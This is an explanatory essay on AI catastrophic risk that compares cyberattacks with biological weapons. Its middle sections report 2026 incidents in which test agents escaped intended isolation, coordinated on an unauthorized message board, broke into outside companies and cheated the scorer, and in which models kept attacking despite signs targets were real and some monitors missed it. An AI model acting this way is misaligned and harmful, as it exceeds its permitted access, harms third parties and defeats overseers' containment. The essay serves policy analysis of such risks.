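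In a reckless break-in, someone gives an agent a harmless task, and the agent attacks an outsider because that seems to be a way to finish it. An agent could also attack in pursuit of aims that nobody gave it, such as gathering money or keeping itself running. Neither case is misuse, because no person intended the harm.

Some cases would be hard to classify. A state might release one of the adaptive cyber weapons that Dubber and Lazar fear and then lose control of it. A criminal might exploit someone else's reckless agents. During the OpenAI incident, one agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it should not attack an outside system, and it paused. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A person able to post such a message could have given the same order.

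### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a difficult hacking test on several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent, meaning one running copy of a model, had to exploit a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work offline and separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not part of the task. Most of this behavior came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

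According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, but that the incident had not affected OpenAI's customer data or services.

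METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior in the week of July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so their days of attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

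OpenAI attributes the incident to models that had learned to cheat for reward, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

This was mainly a reckless break-in, but in parts of it agents came closer to pursuing their own aims. Some stopped working on their tasks and began collecting access and credentials for what they called the "swarm" or "collective". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The group was still largely trying to beat the test, and Greenblatt found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI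 and mentioned deliberate attacks by other people as a separate danger.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic described three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth on September 9. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misconfiguration. It had not told the models which systems were off limits.

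| Model | What it reached | Harm | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional one | It took credentials and user data and deleted records | Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository, then a security company's database | 15 outside systems ran its malicious package | Its reasoning kept calling the setting a simulation |
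| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Unauthorized access | It stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organizations' systems | No worse than the others, in Anthropic's preliminary view | It broke in after trying and failing to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as people want). It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

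The best evidence for the new explanation comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped only by chance, because it continued in most reruns. But Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its task or tried to hide its actions.

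Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) relayed a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, so the model's instructions had probably also said that it was offline. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective.

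Google's incidents happened in May, but the company did not confirm them until September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during an exercise run by Irregular. Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company that, again, shared its name with a real one. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real, and Sabin reports no damage beyond the access itself. Irregular said the internet connection was unintentional.

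The same testing company was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so they are not independent warnings about containment. They are better evidence about the models, since several models from three developers attacked outsiders when they had the chance, and an unintended connection doesn't explain why they did so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July without any misconfiguration. It had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

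Only six of the runs in Anthropic's first review, about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate in the review was therefore probably low because the models rarely faced such a task.

### Hacking ability as a proxy for autonomy risk

An agent acting against its developer's wishes would need resources, and hacking is one way to get them. Stolen credentials give it access to more machines, where it can use the computing power and run copies of itself. The incidents include early examples of this. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed,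 it found a free email service. It sought money only to finish its exercise, but an agent with its own aims would need the same skills.

Hacking ability is also much easier to test than intent. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a practice system, but its reasons are hard to establish. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Simulations can't settle the matter either. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

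A developer that can't measure a model's intent can still use its hacking ability to judge how much harm it could do by hacking. A model that can't break into computer systems can't escape by hacking, whatever its aims, though it might still persuade someone to help it or misuse access it already has. A low score on hacking tests is therefore somewhat reassuring about autonomous agents, but a model that scores well won't necessarily attack anyone.

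Hacking scores seem to be a poor measure of the danger from autonomous agents, because behavior can differ greatly without a matching difference in ability. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, although its underlying skill had not changed. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, far less often than Mythos 5, although both are newer.

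Amodei expects autonomy to become a serious risk later than cyberattacks and biological weapons. His proposal for mandatory testing lists cybersecurity and loss of control separately, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

### What merging them gets wrong

Counting incidents caused by reckless AI agents as misuse makes the evidence for catastrophic misuse look stronger than it is. Catastrophic misuse requires someone who wants great harm or at least accepts the risk of it. A model that attacks a company to cheat on a test provides no evidence that such people exist or have access to a good enough model. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued that OpenAI's incident was more about containment than about attackers, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*).

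In their expert survey, Saeri and colleagues classed a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, from an AI with the wrong goals or from an accident. By that rule, the Hugging Face break-in falls under dangerous capabilities.

California's SB 53 would cover a version of the Hugging Face incident that caused a billion dollars in damage more readily than it would cover many deliberate attacks, because of the law's oversight condition. Someone who relied on the law's wording could conclude that reckless agents are the main cyber danger.

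Treating the two worries as one can also lead governments to choose the wrong remedies. The usual defense against misuse is to control who can use a model, by vetting customers and banning abusers. That would not have prevented any of these incidents, which happened in internal tests rather than during customer use, as Osmonbekov notes of the first three companies. Withholding a model from the public also does not restrict what it does inside the company that made it.

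Testing models before release can add to the danger from reckless agents. To find out how much a model could help a criminal, developers turn off its safeguards, give it a target and encourage it to attack, as they did in the tests that led to the break-ins. Such tests are still useful for judging misuse, but they need secure isolation and someone watching. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter that asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure, and warned that without them a future model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. These measures address agents and do not limit what customers can do.

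Training can also make agents safer by teaching them to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from strangers. It does much less against a determined criminal, who can use an open-weight model instead.

Some safeguards help with both dangers. Anthropic found that the filters it built to stop customers from hacking would have blocked its three main incidents if it had left them on. OpenAI calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But some of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated.

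### The comparison with biology without these incidents

Excluding these incidents leaves most of the evidence on the cyber side of the comparison. Mythos Preview's test results and the alarm that followed date from April, before OpenAI disclosed its break-in. In November, Britain's cyber agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which were carried out by people. The remaining evidence still supports the claims that dangerous capability came first in cybersecurity and that many people want to use it. The case for severity does not change much either, because nobody has reported a death or a billion-dollar loss from any of the excluded incidents.

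Separating misuse from the actions of autonomous agents most affects the evidence that cyberattacks now get more attention. OpenAI's policy blueprint on cyber defense followed a break-in by its own models, and the Senate hearing was about agents. Both show concern about AI and hacking, but only part of that concern is about misuse.

The incidents are also evidence of what a criminal could do with AI. Hugging Face was a working company, whereas AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. The company publicly disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own models. A person with the same model could presumably have directed a similar attack, though it would have been expensive, since hundreds of agents took part and the main ones used extremely large amounts of computation. Anthropic's first three incidents are weaker evidence, because Claude used basic methods such as exploiting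 weak passwords.

Sorting the biological evidence in the same way removes almost nothing, because the laboratory trials and the five cases that Anthropic reported all concern people using AI. No published case involves an agent that tried to make a pathogen on its own initiative, and an agent would still need people to do the laboratory work. For now, autonomy therefore adds more to the danger from hacking than from biological weapons.

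If autonomous agents count as a separate risk, they are a third candidate for the nearest catastrophe, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei put autonomy last of the three in June. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company without instructions to do so, while nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Judged by events so far, the autonomy risk has materialized before the biological one, though on a far smaller scale than Amodei has in mind.

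## Why the soonest risk and the gravest risk need not be the same

The danger most likely to strike next can do less harm on average than one that may not strike for centuries. People tend to name cyberattacks as the AI catastrophe that will come first and biological weapons as the one that will do the most harm, and both answers can be right. Published estimates mostly suggest that they are, though the case for biological weapons depends on rare events that nobody can measure well and on the monetary value assigned to a life.

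### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how smaller wars could raise larger risks. They split the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

If people try two attacks a year, one in 20 succeeds, and each success costs $10 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year.

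Kempkey and colleagues think AI will probably raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success as agents improve. A plotter can keep asking a model for advice without confiding in anyone who might inform the police. The researchers consider more severe attacks only a realistic possibility, because someone still has to obtain materials and carry out the attack. They judge the direction of each change but not its size. They also treat terrorism as a whole, so they don't rank cyberattacks against biological weapons, though the formula can be applied to both.

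In cybersecurity, AI mainly increases how many attacks are attempted and how often they succeed. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, argues that the number of attacks has been limited mainly by a shortage of skilled people, and that AI is removing that limit. AI might also make attacks more severe. Halstead and Righetti expect it to help attackers avoid the kind of coding mistake that limited WannaCry's damage.

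In biology, AI mainly affects whether attacks succeed. Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models lone attackers. In one scenario, AI coaching enables many more science and engineering graduates to make a virus. Righetti also doubles the share who would try, because people are more willing to attempt something that might work. Attacks become more severe only in a further scenario, where AI also helps find more dangerous viruses.

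Because the factors multiply, raising two at once can increase expected deaths far more than raising either alone. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of them who are willing rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

The stages of an attack that AI doesn't make easier can also limit how much it raises the overall chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to both dangers and treats a biological attack as a series of stages that must all succeed. If one physical stage has a 1% chance of success, an attacker whose AI made every other stage certain would still have only a 1% chance of succeeding overall. The attacker's odds improve if there is more than one way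 through the difficult stage. For example, two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harm if it happens | $10 billion | 1 million deaths, at $5 million each |
| Expected harm each year | $1 billion | $5 billion |
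| Chance of at least one in ten years | 65% | 1% |

If the two attacks are independent and their yearly chances stay constant, the cyberattack comes first about 99% of the time. The biological attack still has five times the expected harm. Their expected harms would be equal if the yearly chance of the biological attack were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Two people who agree about everything else will therefore rank the dangers by expected harm in opposite orders if one puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10,000.

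They can't tell from history who is right, because fifty years without such an attack would be 95% likely if the yearly chance were 0.1%, and 99% likely if it were 0.02%. Righetti warns that people find it very hard to distinguish between probabilities this small, and that their answers are open to psychological bias.

Real forecasters also separate the first disaster from the worst. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often named deliberate weaponization of AI by people. These categories overlap, because a cyberattack can be deliberate,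 and the question also covered accidents.

The same experts thought a far larger disaster much less likely. The median expert estimated a 5% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. The institute's summary does not break that figure down by cause, so we can't tell from it whether the panel thought biology was the graver danger.

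### What the published estimates give

The next table replaces the invented figures with published ones. It shows how much harm AI might add each year, valuing each life at $8.75 million, a figure Righetti takes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

| Source of harm | Added deaths a year | Added cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer worms (Halstead and Righetti) | Not counted | $1 billion to $10 billion |
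| All AI-enabled cyberattacks (Anterola and colleagues) | Not counted | $68 billion |
| The same, without everyday cybercrime | Not counted | $18 billion |
| Epidemics (Williams and colleagues) | At least 1,200 | At least $10.5 billion |
| Epidemics, Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| Epidemics, Righetti's own estimate | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Epidemics, if AI also helps find new viruses | 50,000 | $440 billion |

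The estimates for biology are higher than those for worms in every row, but the size of the gap is very uncertain, both because the estimates assume different advances in AI and because the range for biology is itself wide. With AI coaching, Righetti's 90% range for total expected deaths is about 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or roughly $10 billion to $2.7 trillion. The bottom of that range is about equal to the top of the range for worms.

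Cyberattacks can overtake biology if we count everyday crime. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, available to the public through an online service, would add $68 billion a year in losses. That exceeds the figure from Righetti's reviewers. But about 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which cause many small losses. Anterola and colleagues chose their inputs for illustration and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. They gave no equivalent figure for biology because they found the evidence too thin.

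Someone who wants to reduce the total harm from AI misuse could therefore reasonably start with cybercrime, but this would not show that cyberattacks are the greater catastrophic risk.

### When rare disasters dominate the average

A distribution has a fat tail if rare, extreme outcomes account for much of its average. Losses from computer worms and epidemics have fat tails because both spread from victim to victim. Human height does not, since no adult is ten times as tall as another.

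In Halstead and Righetti's survey on worm damage, for example, the median expert saw a 20% chance that worms would cost between $100 million and $1 billion in 2026, and a 0.095% chance that they would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The larger loss is about 200 times less likely, but it adds at least $950 million to the expected loss, while the smaller one adds at most $200 million.

Righetti found the same pattern in data on natural epidemics. For epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Forecasters, especially subject experts, thought people were much less likely to cause an epidemic that large than the historical data would suggest. The expected harm therefore depends largely on how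 analysts treat these few extreme cases.

A fat tail also makes the median a misleading guide to expected harm, which is a mean. Righetti's headline figures are medians, and some of his simulated results are far higher, so his figures probably understate expected harm. If his uncertainty with AI coaching roughly follows a lognormal curve, a standard shape for quantities that vary by large multiples, the mean would be about four times the median.

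Extreme cyber losses may also be growing. *Sovereign by necessity* cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that their size had quadrupled since 2017. Averages from past attacks could therefore underestimate future losses, even before allowing for AI.

### What a death is worth

In the invented example, the biological attack has the greater expected harm only if a death is valued at more than $1 million. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, a tenth of the cyberattack's, at the $100,000 per death implied by the expert survey's thresholds, and $20 billion a year at the $20 million implied by SB 53.

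Governments normally value a life at far more than $100,000, and at any usual value biology stays ahead in the example. Some people object to pricing deaths at all, and Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties in their biological model partly to avoid a disputed conversion to dollars. But a government with one budget has to choose between the risks, and its choice will imply some exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Righetti's dollar figures also omit illness and lost business, and the cyber figures omit deaths.

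Permanent loss, such as human extinction, is even harder to value, and forecasters disagree greatly about how likely an engineered pathogen is to cause extinction. In the 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 0.01%, and the median biological risk expert put it at 1%.

With 8 billion people alive, those chances mean 800,000 and 80 million expected deaths, or roughly 10,000 and 1 million a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. Even the lower figure, from the superforecasters, nearly equals Righetti's whole estimate for lone attackers with AI coaching. Counting the people who would never be born makes both figures far larger, and extinction then outweighs almost everything else in the comparison.

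### When preparation has to start

When to start preparing for a danger depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger will arrive. Suppose a cyber danger will arrive in one year and defenders need three months to prepare, while a biological danger will arrive in four years and defenders need five years to prepare. Defenders could wait nine months before starting the cyber work, but they should have started the biological work a year ago.

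Biological defenses take longer to prepare than cyber defenses, because vaccines take longer to develop than software patches. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months. No country could build a full biological defense in that time.

Early action can be wasteful if the danger is 20 years away, because supplies expire and better technology comes along. The strongest candidates for early spending are therefore measures that would be useful even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon. Cleaner indoor air and faster outbreak detection, for example, would also help against natural diseases.

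How long a danger lasts also matters. Halstead and Righetti think defenders could start to benefit from an advance in AI hacking within a year. If the cyber risk in the invented example lasted one year and the biological risk lasted ten, the expected harm would be $1 billion from the cyber risk and $50 billion from the biological risk. A short period of danger is still a reason to hurry, because cyber defenses that arrive after it ends will prevent little harm.

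### The case for putting the nearest danger first

There is a good argument for ranking risks by how soon they could occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that criminals already use AI in real cyberattacks. Defenders can therefore see what works and correct their mistakes, whereas someone who misjudges a once-in-a-thousand-years event may never find out.

A nearer risk may also be easier to reduce. Suppose that in the invented example $100 million would halve the cyber risk for a year but cut the biological risk by only 5%. The money would prevent $500 million in expected harm if spent on cybersecurity and $250 million if spent on biosecurity, so it would be better spent on the smaller risk. Biosecurity would be the better choice only if the same sum could cut the biological risk by more than 10%.

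Expected-value reasoning can justify almost any spending to prevent a speculative catastrophe. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone alive comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, or $70 billion at Righetti's value per life. Nobody could disprove a probability that small, so anyone with a frightening story could demand a huge budget. In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that handing the wallet over maximizes expected value, even though he is almost certainly lying.

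The best reply is that a small probability need not be arbitrary. Insurers routinely plan for losses they expect once in 200 years. Righetti builds his estimate from the number of people with the necessary skills, the share who would try and the chance that an outbreak would spread. A critic can challenge each of these inputs, but the mugger's promise has no such inputs to challenge. The share who would try is still largely guesswork, which is a reason to distrust any single figure and to test the ranking across a wide range of values. Ignoring unlikely extreme outcomes would not consistently favor cyberattacks either, because the trillion-dollar worm is also speculative.

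Firm evidence of a danger doesn't make the danger larger. Cyberattacks have a long record partly because most are survivable. Always ranking the best-documented danger first would put frequent, moderate harms ahead of rare, enormous ones.

The same bias affects public attention. People tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example, which psychologists call availability bias. Righetti cites it as a reason not to rely too heavily on past attacks. If a government paid for defenses only after a disaster of the same kind, then under the invented figures, over 20 years there would be an 88% chance that it had reason to spend on cybersecurity and a 98% chance that it spent nothing on biology, even though biology carries five times the expected harm.
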